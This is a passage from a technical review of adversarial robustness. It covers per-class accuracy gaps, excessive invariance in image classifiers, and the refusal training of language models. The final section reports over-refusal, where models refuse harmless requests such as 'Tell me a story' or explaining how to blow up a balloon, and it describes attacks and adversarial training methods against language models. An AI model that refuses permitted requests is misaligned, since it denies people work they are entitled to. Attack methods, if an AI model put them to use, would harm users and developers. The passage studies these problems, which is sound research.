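Benz and colleagues doubt that non-robust features have much to do with the gap, although an obvious explanation is that cats and dogs share a broad shape and differ in finer details, which adversarial training removes. They trained one network on data in which mainly robust features predicted the label, and another on data in which mainly non-robust features did. Accuracy varied between classes in both networks.

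That result rules out the idea that uneven accuracy comes from only one kind of feature. Adversarial training could still make the unevenness worse by removing non-robust features that some classes need more than others. For example, cats could be hard to recognize from either robust or non-robust features alone, but much easier from both together. Removing the non-robust features would then reduce accuracy more for cats than for cars. A better test would remove those features gradually and record how much accuracy each class loses.

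The most vulnerable class also depends on how the image is changed. In the same study, cats were the most vulnerable under attack, but dogs were the most vulnerable to most of the natural kinds of image damage tested, such as frost. Under Gaussian noise, the network labeled many images of other classes as frogs, which made frogs appear unusually easy to classify.

### Larger budgets, larger gaps

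Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, varied the training budget on CIFAR-10 and tested every network with the same single-step attack of 16/255. Robust accuracy for four of the classes was as follows:

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
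| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Training against stronger attacks made the network less robust to attacks on images of cats and deer, even though its average robust accuracy rose by 12 points. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across classes grew from about 11 points to 20.

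The researchers found the same growth in variance with stronger multi-step attacks, but that evidence is weaker. Under one such attack, the network trained with the smallest budget had an average robust accuracy of 3.3%, with every class near zero, so accuracy could vary little between classes. The falling accuracy on cats and deer is more convincing because this floor effect cannot produce it.

Ma and colleagues also prove, for a linear model, that the variance grows with the budget. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a gap and an incorrect inequality in the proof of another theorem in Ma and colleagues' paper. The criticism does not affect the experiments.

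### Rare classes in real images

Hu and colleagues deliberately made one class rare. Their theory separates two effects of robustness on data from normal distributions. First, a robust classifier may have to weight its features differently, which lowers accuracy on both classes. Second, the classes are effectively closer together, so their relative frequencies have more influence on the classifier's predictions, which hurts only the rare class.

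One example shows how dropping weak features and class imbalance combine to hurt the rare class. In one class, each example has 4 strong features with a mean of 1 and 48 weak features with a mean of 0.5. In the other class, these means are negative. The l-infinity budget is 0.75, and one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. An ordinary classifier misclassifies fewer than one in a thousand examples of either class. The robust classifier drops the weak features, which would raise the error to only 2.3% if the classes were equally common. With the imbalance, it misclassifies half of the rare class and almost none of the common class.

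The researchers then trained networks to distinguish two ImageNet classes, reducing the number of images of one class. The table shows clean accuracy, averaged over five runs, for the largest of three budgets under one of the two norms they tested.

| Common to rare | Ordinary, common class | Ordinary, rare class | Robust, common class | Robust, rare class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 94% |
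| 2 to 1 | 100% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 5 to 1 | 100% | 97% | 99% | 66% |
| 10 to 1 | 100% | 95% | 99% | 49% |

Moving from equal classes to a ratio of 10 to 1 lowered accuracy on the rare class by 4 points with ordinary training and 45 points with adversarial training. On test images with the same ratio, the adversarially trained classifier would have an overall accuracy of about 94% despite misclassifying half of the rare class. With two smaller perturbation budgets, accuracy on the rare class was higher, at 64% and 79%. The drop was smaller on an easier task, telling apart two handwritten digits, where accuracy on the rare digit fell from 97% to 88% at a ratio of 10 to 1.

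The results were different for cats and dogs, a pair of CIFAR-10 classes. When one class outnumbered the other 2 to 1, adversarial training with the largest budget under either norm cut accuracy on the rare class from 33% to zero. At 10 to 1, the ordinary network already recognized none of the rare class, so adversarial training could not widen the gap. These classes are also hard to classify. Even with equal numbers of cats and dogs, one of the robust networks averaged 19% accuracy on one class and 85% on the other, so this comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. The ImageNet pair gives cleaner evidence about rarity because its two classes had almost the same accuracy when they were equally common.

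### When robustness helps the rare class

Hu and colleagues also found that robustness can narrow the gap when they replaced the normal distribution with the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are far more common. If the two centers are far enough apart, the best robust linear classifier makes fewer errors on the rare class than the best ordinary one, and more on the common class. With a class ratio of 10 to 1 and a budget of a quarter of the distance between the centers, a separation of about seven times the distribution's scale parameter in some feature is enough.

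The difference comes from where the boundary lies. With widely separated Cauchy classes, the best boundary is a roughly fixed fraction of the way from the midpoint to the rare class's center. An attack effectively pulls the centers inward, so the boundary also moves inward and leaves more room for the rare class. With normal distributions, the boundary moves outward instead. If the imbalance is extreme, neither the standard nor the robust Cauchy classifier ever predicts the rare class, so robustness makes no difference.

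It is unclear how often real images meet the favorable conditions. Hu and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 resembles the Cauchy case more than handwritten digits do, because 52% of its images count as outliers after rescaling, compared with 13% and 16% for the two digits. But about half of a large normal sample would also count as outliers by that definition in a space with so many dimensions, so 52% does not indicate extreme values. In the cat and dog experiment, the smallest budget under one norm raised accuracy on the rare class from 33% to 36% at a ratio of 2 to 1, but that gain is within the variation between runs.

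The stronger evidence that robust optimization can improve fairness comes from methods that guard against changes in how common each group is, instead of changes to the pixels. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to minimize the loss on the worst-performing group. In one task, nearly all the water birds appeared in front of water, so ordinary networks often failed on the few in front of land. Combined with strong regularization, the method raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 points across three tasks and kept average accuracy high. So optimizing for a worst case does not by itself harm minorities. The effect depends on whether training minimizes the average loss under worst-case perturbations or the loss on the worst-performing group.

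### Data augmentation

Data augmentation is a milder constraint than adversarial training. A developer randomly crops, flips or recolors training images and keeps their labels, so the network learns to give the same answer under typical changes rather than the most damaging ones. This usually raises average accuracy, but it can still lower accuracy on particular classes.

*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) found that adding random crops to the training of an ImageNet network cut its accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. A crop that leaves one object recognizable may remove the part that identifies another, so no single cropping range suits every class. But weight decay, which only keeps a network's parameters small, also lowered accuracy on some classes, so some of the harm may be unrelated to the changes that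 the network learns to ignore.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) traces many of these losses to the labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even when several would fit. For example, it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and an academic gown often appears in the same picture as a mortarboard. Augmentation can make a network switch from predicting one class in such a pair to predicting the other. Accuracy on the first class then falls, even though the new predictions are just as reasonable.

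Many of the reported losses shrank or disappeared when measured with annotations that allow several labels per image. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, often appeared together with another class, or differed from another only in fine detail. Some real losses remained, and choosing the augmentation separately for the affected classes reduced them.

Ambiguous labels are less likely to explain the CIFAR-10 results, since few people would accept "dog" as a label for a clear photograph of a cat. But the images are only 32 pixels wide, and an attack may make some of them ambiguous. If so, a higher error rate on cats would partly reflect a perturbation budget that is too large for that class.

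### Remedies and their cost

Most remedies give more weight to the classes on which a model does badly. This can work very well for a rare class. In the example with odds of 4 to 1, weighting both classes equally makes q zero and returns the boundary to the midpoint, whatever the budget. At a budget of 0.5, the rare class's recall rises from 35% to 84% on clean inputs and from 19% to 69% under attack. But overall accuracy falls from 86% to 84% on clean inputs and from 81% to 69% under attack.

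Weighting classes equally cannot help the hard classes in CIFAR-10, because they already count equally. After each pass through the training data, Benz and colleagues' method added 0.05 to the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and subtracted 0.05 from the weights of the others. The worst-class figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the reported gap between that class and the average.

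| Training and test | Average, before and after | Worst class, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, clean images | 92.9% → 91.1% | 84% → 88% |
| Adversarial training, clean images | 78.9% → 75% | 49% → 65% |
| Adversarial training, attacked images | 48.8% → 40.2% | 18% → 25% |

This looks like a reasonable trade on clean images, but the losses are large under attack. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points while the average fell by 8.6, so the other nine classes must have lost about 10 points each on average. The overall loss was even larger in an ordinary network when cats were given a hundred times the normal weight, which raised their accuracy from 83.7% to 97.0% but cut overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%.

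Reweighting moves a boundary without adding any information about which side an image belongs on. If cats and dogs really are hard to separate within the budget, recognizing more cats means mislabeling more dogs. Later methods try to make better use of the information available:

- Xu and colleagues limit how far each class's error may exceed the average. They treat clean errors separately from errors that only an attack causes, and adjust both the weight and the training budget of each class.
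- Ma and colleagues add a penalty on the variance of the classes' losses under attack.
- Class-wise calibrated training, from 2023, adapts the strength of the attack to each class as training goes on. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), it also changes how training averages the network's parameters over time.
- Worst-class training minimizes the loss of whichever class is doing worst.
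- A method called DAFA sets weights and budgets so that robustness shifts between similar classes, such as from dogs to cats.

In tests by Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), a standard network had a robust accuracy of 71.9% on ships and 21.2% on cats, a gap that an attacker could exploit by concentrating on cats. Their paper, *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, argues that most earlier methods choose class weights by rules of thumb. Their own method, class-optimal distribution adversarial training, looks for the class weights that maximize the network's loss, within a limit on how unequal the weights can be, and then trains the network to lower that loss.

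The limit uses the χ² divergence, which for K classes is K times the sum of the squared differences between each weight and 1/K. If the limit is ρ and no weight would fall below zero, the worst weights are

$$w_k=\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\rho}\;\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}\right)$$

where Rₖ is the loss of class k under attack, R̄ is the average over classes and s is their standard deviation. Substituting these weights gives a total loss of R̄ + √ρ × s. The network therefore minimizes the average loss plus a charge for unevenness, and ρ sets the price. With ρ = 0 this is standard adversarial training, and with a large enough ρ all the weight falls on the worst class.

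For example, if ρ is 0.25 and we replace the losses with the error rates under attack that Xu and colleagues measured for four classes, cats get 42% of the weight, dogs 32%, ships 15% and cars 11%. Because the formula gives the weights directly, training can update them together with the network instead of in a separate step. Zhi and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several datasets, but the trade-off remains, and someone has to decide how to weigh it by choosing ρ.

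Newer work continues both to reduce the gap and to measure it. *Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* trains a network on another network's class probabilities instead of on bare labels, and adjusts those probabilities to counter the bias against hard classes. *GF-Score* (2026) measures how unevenly robustness is spread across a model's classes, without retraining or attacking the model. This makes it practical for checking models that other people have trained, most of which come with only an average robustness score.

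All these methods need a label for every group they protect. CIFAR-10 labels every cat image as a cat, so a developer can see that the model does badly on cats and give those images more weight. The methods can't protect a subgroup without its own label, such as the faintest nodules in a set of X-rays or the speakers of a minority dialect.

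## Changes that matter but leave the prediction unchanged

When a change within the budget alters what an image shows, adversarial training teaches the model to keep its original answer, which is now wrong. Researchers call this failure excessive invariance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. An excessively invariant classifier still labels the new image 3.

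### Two kinds of adversarial example

Both kinds start from an input x that the model f classifies correctly and alter it within a budget ε to produce x*. O(x) is the correct label for x, which in practice is the label people would give.

| | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's answer | Changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x) | Stays the same: f(x*) = f(x) |
| Correct answer | Stays the same: O(x*) = O(x) | Changes to another class: O(x*) ≠ O(x) |
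| Size of the change | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε | ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε |
| Example | A 3 with faint noise, which the model labels 5 | A 3 redrawn as a 5, which the model still labels 3 |

For sensitivity-based examples, researchers usually assume without checking that the correct answer stays the same. Invariance-based examples need a limit on the size of the change because otherwise any 8 that the model misclassifies as a 3 would count as an altered 3.

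An earlier paper, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used no such limit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that can also run in reverse. It turns a photograph into 1,000 numbers that determine the class probabilities and many more that don't affect them. The researchers combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the classifier in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first.

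That network was trained with an ordinary loss, so robustness objectives are not the only cause of excessive invariance. Once a model can predict the label well from a few features, using the others does little to reduce that loss. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether robustness objectives make the problem worse.

### The mismatch between distance and meaning

Simple measures of distance between images do not match human judgment. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Moving it one pixel sideways changes 40 pixels and leaves it a 1. Adding a 16-pixel bar at the top turns it into a 7. If we measure distance by the number of changed pixels (the l0 norm), the 7 is closer to the original than the shifted 1 is.

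A budget of 15 pixels excludes both the 7 and the shifted 1, so the model may still misclassify the 1 after a harmless shift. Raising the budget to 40 pixels covers both, so a model that meets the objective for this image must classify the 7 as a 1.

In general, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. If some harmless change to x is larger than ε*(x), any budget large enough to cover it also requires the model to give a wrong answer after the class-changing one. Choosing a separate budget for each image would not help, because both changes start from the same image.

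When the budget exceeds ε*(x), every model that meets the objective makes the error. With a smaller budget, a model might still make it, but could have learned to handle shifts in some other way. People read both the shifted 1 and the 7 correctly, so it is possible to avoid both errors, but robustness within a fixed distance cannot guarantee that a model will.

The same mismatch occurs in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in a photograph, a change with an l2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, was imperceptible.

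A better distance could fix this, but the paper proves that building a perfectly matched one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfectly matched distance places every image of x's class closer to x than any image of another class. With such a distance, we could store one labeled image of each digit and classify any new image by finding the nearest of the ten, which would always be the correct digit. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we could define a perfectly matched distance as 0 between two images with the same label and 1 between any others.

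So anyone who could build this distance would already have solved the problem the robustness objective was meant to help with. But the proof applies only to a perfect match, and an imperfect distance that is better than the usual norms could still reduce both kinds of error.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits, the only images on which networks could then withstand large perturbations. For each test image, they rotated, shifted, slanted and resized the training images of other digits, and looked for the closest match.

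For the l0 version, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried copying different combinations of them into the test image. They kept the combination that a generative network scored as the most likely image of the new digit. The successful images had a median of 25 changed pixels. For the l-infinity version, they moved each pixel toward its value in the matching image by at most 0.3 or 0.4, where 1 is the full brightness range. One of the researchers also edited 50 test images by hand.

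Forty people then each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit. The last two columns below show how often networks gave the new digit for the images that most people read differently after the change.

| Alteration | Successful alterations | Ordinary network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
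| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l0 | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| l-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| l-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The adversarially trained network had an l-infinity budget of 0.3, so only the middle row tests it within that budget. Each row started with 100 images, and the l-infinity percentages come from a few dozen images at most. But all five robust networks in the study agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did on all three sets of images.

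Training with larger budgets made networks agree with people less. This harm extended to changes larger than the training budget, where the training gave little protection. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against attacks of 0.3, yet it did worse than an ordinary network on images altered by up to 0.3 in ways that changed their meaning.

The most striking result concerns a published network with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the test images, its developers had proved that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its answer away from the correct label. On the 100 automatically altered images with that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 60%.)

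Even that figure makes the network look better than it was. The network gave a label other than the original on only four images, so it can have agreed with people on a new digit at most four times, although people saw a new digit in more than 30. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A network that always gave the original label would have scored about the same, because people saw a new digit in 88% of those images.

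*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives a simple example of how this can happen. It describes a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5. This step makes the classifier very robust because it removes most small changes. But it also removes a stroke of brightness 0.4 drawn on a black background, even if people can see that the stroke turns a 1 into a 4.

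Ordinary test scores do not reveal the problem because the dataset, whose digits are tidy and centered, contains few such images. Some features also predict the label in this dataset without defining it. For example, according to Tramèr and colleagues, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and remains so under a perturbation budget of 0.4.

Their mathematical model has two such features. The first is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the correct answer. The second is +1 or −1 and matches the answer in, say, 99% of the dataset. A budget of 0.99 can flip the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature therefore has a robust accuracy of 99%, even though it ignores the feature that defines the answer. The budgets discussed earlier removed weak features that only helped with a prediction.

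### What a certificate guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (2026) defines a robustness certificate as a worst-case guarantee that a model will give the same prediction for every input within a distance r of the original. If the model cannot provide the guarantee, it abstains. The certificate proves only that the model's prediction is stable. As with a training budget, we still have to assume that no change within r alters the correct answer, which no analysis of the network can establish. This assumption is false for handwritten digits at a radius of 0.4.

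Robust accuracy has the same weakness, as Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. Robust accuracy compares the model's answer on the altered image with the correct answer for the original. If the alteration has changed the correct answer, the model is marked wrong for giving the new answer and right for giving the old one.

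A larger certified radius is therefore not always safer. Suppose a network correctly labels a scan as healthy, and the certified radius is large enough to include a version of that scan with a faint tumor. The certificate guarantees that the network would miss the tumor. Anyone who relies on a certificate needs separate evidence that the correct answer stays the same within the radius. One way to get it is to have experts try to change the correct answer by altering the input within that radius, as Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

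Missed changes are easier to detect on tasks where a computer can work out the correct answer. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) tests networks that learn to carry out algorithms on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Every addition made to a graph during training left the answer unchanged, so the networks could meet the objective by responding less to any addition. The paper recommends also testing such training with additions of the same kind that provably change the answer.

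In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) found excessive invariance in every graph network they tested, on both artificial and real graphs. Letting the networks use the known labels of other points in the graph reduced this invariance and improved both accuracy and robustness. They also proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when a network classifies a newly added point, if robustness means keeping the answer only while it is still correct. This suggests that part of the conflict comes from the choice of distance.

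### Smaller budgets on photographs

The strongest evidence for excessive invariance comes from digits with budgets of 0.3 or 0.4, about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) treats changes of 8/255 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some attacks partly change what an image shows, such as making a frog look somewhat like a deer, and at 32/255 many change it completely. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9% with standard adversarial training, and from 80.5% to 75.3% with TRADES. Addepalli and colleagues attribute these drops to training images that no longer match their labels.

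Bartoldson and colleagues suggested that even 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. Three of them and GPT-4 labeled each of the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. The researchers classed 727 images as invalid because too few of the four labelers recognized the original class. Excluding these raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. These are not invariance-based examples, because the network changed its answer along with the people. Bartoldson and colleagues did not look for images on which people changed their answer but the network did not, so their study cannot show how common excessive invariance is at this budget.

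The gap between training budgets and meaningful changes seems wider on larger photographs. The usual l2 training budget for robust networks on these images is 3. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks to design changes with an l2 size of 30, then showed people the changed images for a fifth of a second. About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category, although random changes of that size hardly affect people.

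Changes had to be about twice as large to alter people's answers as often as the robust networks' answers, so the networks were still too sensitive to these changes. But the researchers had searched for changes that affected a network, which made them unlikely to find any that people notice and networks ignore.

Muthukumar and colleagues tried to design a better distance for photographs. It measures how far a change moves an image toward photographs of other classes, using 50 examples from each class. A score of 1 means the change has moved the image halfway to one of those examples. They compared ordinary damage, such as blur and noise, with changes that replaced the whole photograph with one from another class. No single l-infinity budget could exclude the replacements without also excluding many kinds of harmless damage, but the new distance separated most of the damage from the replacements.

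Replacing an entire photograph is an easy case, though. A change's score cannot exceed twice its l2 size divided by the distance to the other photograph. The pineapple edit has a size of 19, so it could reach a score of 1 only if a photograph of another class lay within 38 of the original. Photographs are usually farther apart than that, so the edit would probably count as harmless under the new distance.

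### Training on both kinds of example

If a model becomes excessively invariant because it sees only changes that preserve the correct answer, training could also include changes that alter the answer. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on handwritten digits. They found that the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues did not label its altered images correctly, so they asked ten people to label 500 of the images and used the most common answer for each. The correction does not affect the results of Tramèr and colleagues, who had compared the networks' answers with people's answers.

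The last column shows accuracy on hand-made images whose correct answer had changed.

| Training | Clean images | Attacked images | Images with a new correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then answer-changing images with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then answer-changing images with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
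| Both kinds together, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of image together gave the best compromise. On images with a new correct answer, it scored 13 points higher than adversarial training alone, but still lower than ordinary training. On attacked images, it scored 10 points lower than adversarial training alone. The study used only 500 images with a new correct answer for training, and the results fluctuated during training.

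A program can produce answer-changing examples more easily in text, by replacing words with their opposites. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested BERT, a language model from 2018, on a task in which a model must label one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. The paper used two kinds of attack. A synonym attack succeeds if the model wrongly changes its answer, and an antonym attack succeeds if the model wrongly keeps it.

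| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With synonym swaps | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| With both kinds of swap | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training on synonyms alone made the model more likely to ignore a reversal of meaning, though its accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed. The combined method trains the model to represent a sentence more like its synonym version and less like its antonym version. Synonym and antonym attacks both succeeded less often than after ordinary training, but the model lost much of the protection against synonym attacks that training on synonyms alone had provided.

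Some of the antonym attacks may not expose real errors, because replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the correct answer. The training and tests also used the same kinds of swap, which leaves open whether a model that learns to notice one kind of answer-changing edit will also notice others. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* raises the same question for graphs.

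## Refusal training and harmless requests

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained a language model on harmful requests paired with standard refusals. The model then refused to explain how to blow up a house, as intended, but also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Researchers call this over-refusal. It resembles excessive invariance in image models, because changing one word changed the correct response but not the model's refusal.

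### Refusal as a constant output

Training a model to refuse a harmful request in any wording has the same parts as robust training on images:

| | Robust training on images | Refusal training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting input | A labeled image | A harmful request |
| Permitted changes | Pixel changes within a budget | Rewordings that leave the request harmful |
| Output to keep constant | The image's own label | A refusal |
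| Inputs the model may get wrong | Altered images whose correct label has changed | Harmless requests that share the wording |

Refusal training differs from norm-bounded robustness training in several ways. No norm defines the permitted rewordings, so developers can only give examples, and the model generalizes from these in ways that nobody specified. The proofs about perturbation budgets therefore don't apply to refusal training. Nothing shows that a model that refuses every harmful rewording must also refuse some harmless requests, and people can usually tell harmful rewordings from harmless requests.

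A model trained only on harmful requests can meet its objective perfectly by refusing everything, because refusal is the correct response to every harmful request. By contrast, an image classifier that gives every image the same answer gets most of them wrong, because each image has to keep its own label. Developers prevent blanket refusal by adding harmless requests with ordinary answers to the training data. These examples are easy to write, whereas Rauter and colleagues needed people to label their altered digits.

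A robust image network may stop computing weak features altogether, whereas a language model trained to refuse may still have the knowledge to answer but not use it.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with XSTest and OR-Bench, two benchmarks from 2024. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, along with similarly worded prompts that are harmful. OR-Bench has 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts in ten categories that models often refuse, and a smaller set of especially difficult ones. It also includes toxic prompts, to expose models that answer everything. To count refusals, researchers either search the responses for phrases such as "I cannot" or have another language model judge them. Phrase searches take little compute, but they can miss an unusually worded refusal or count an answer that merely begins with an apology.

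*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench. A model's refusal rate was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how often it produced harmful content in response to toxic prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata-7B did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.

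A model can avoid most harmful output without refusing many harmless requests. But the 21 models also differ in size, training data and general ability, so comparing them does not show that a particular model could be made to refuse more often without also refusing more harmless requests.

Most of those models were already old. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested newer ones in May 2026 on the same set of biology prompts, which ranged from ordinary research questions to ones with possible harmful uses. Developers set very different thresholds for refusing these prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate research requests.

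To find out whether safety training itself causes over-refusal, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the same three pretrained models in different ways. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each refused:

| Safety training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
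| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Preference optimization | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Over-refusal rose in every case, even though the data for both kinds of fine-tuning contained four harmless prompts for every safety-related one. Adding harmless examples is therefore not enough by itself to prevent over-refusal. Preference optimization used a different dataset because it needs pairs of better and worse answers.

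Training Gemma to reason about whether a request was harmful before responding barely increased its refusals of harmless requests. It also cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 72.1% to 7.9%. On a harder set, however, 38.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 3.4% after preference optimization.

### Adversarial training of language models

Some researchers apply the min-max method of Mądry and colleagues directly to language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues perturb these numbers instead of the text.

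Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe response y and a harmful response ŷ. The inner step looks for a change δ to the embeddings that makes the harmful response more likely. It follows the gradient for ten steps and keeps the change to each token's embedding within a limit ε. The outer step then adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

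where f is the probability that the model gives to a response. The first expectation rewards the model for refusing under attack and penalizes it for complying. The second covers harmless requests xᵤ with ordinary answers yᵤ, and keeps the model from refusing everything.

This method does have a norm, but it measures distance between lists of numbers, not between meanings. Most of the altered embeddings do not correspond to any real word. Training against them still protected models from many attacks written in ordinary text, using about 1/299 as much computation as R2D2, an earlier method that searched for text attacks during training.

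To check for over-refusal, the researchers wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", phrased as commands like the harmful training requests. In the table, CAT is the method above, and CAPO is a version that keeps the model close to its original behavior instead of using harmless examples. The last two columns show how often attacks succeed when they add optimized text to a request and when they use another model to rewrite it.

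| Model | Adversarial training | Harmless requests answered | Added text | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | None | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
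| Zephyr | R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

R2D2 had the worst over-refusal, although it was trained on seven harmless examples for every harmful one. It refused both "Tell me a story" and a command to explain how to build a bomb, but answered both when they began with "Could you please". It had apparently learned to treat the grammar of a command as a sign of harm.

Standard tests missed this problem. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 61.7%, slightly better than an ordinary Zephyr model. But MMLU prompts usually omit the chat markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. When the researchers added them, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while the ordinary model refused none.

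Results with CAT and CAPO show that adversarial training does not inevitably cause over-refusal. Gemma and Mistral became harder to attack and still answered all 40 harmless requests. CAT made Phi-3-mini refuse about a third of these requests without making rewriting attacks any less successful, while CAPO did better on all three measures.

Later results are similarly uneven. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduced WARDEN, which gives more weight to the attacks that a model handles worst. Each attack's weight is proportional to exp(L/τ), where L is the model's loss on that attack and a smaller τ favors the hard cases more strongly. If three attacks have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 4, the fourth gets 87% of the weight when τ is 1, compared with 25% if all four were weighted equally.

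Adding one version of WARDEN to CAPO reduced the average success rate of attacks on Zephyr from 22.6% to 12.1%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests that Zephyr answered from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Mistral, the same combination reduced the attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. Combining WARDEN with another method reduced the attack success rate on Zephyr to zero, and the model refused no harmless requests.

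The researchers used the same 40 harmless requests, so each refusal lowers the answer rate by 2.5 percentage points. Two Llama-3-8B models trained with CAT, one published earlier and one retrained for the study, answered 85% and 100% of the requests. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, but a fall from 97.5% to 47.5% is probably too large to be chance.

### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to what harmful training requests share with harmless ones. One of its examples is a request for steps for breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents from an office.

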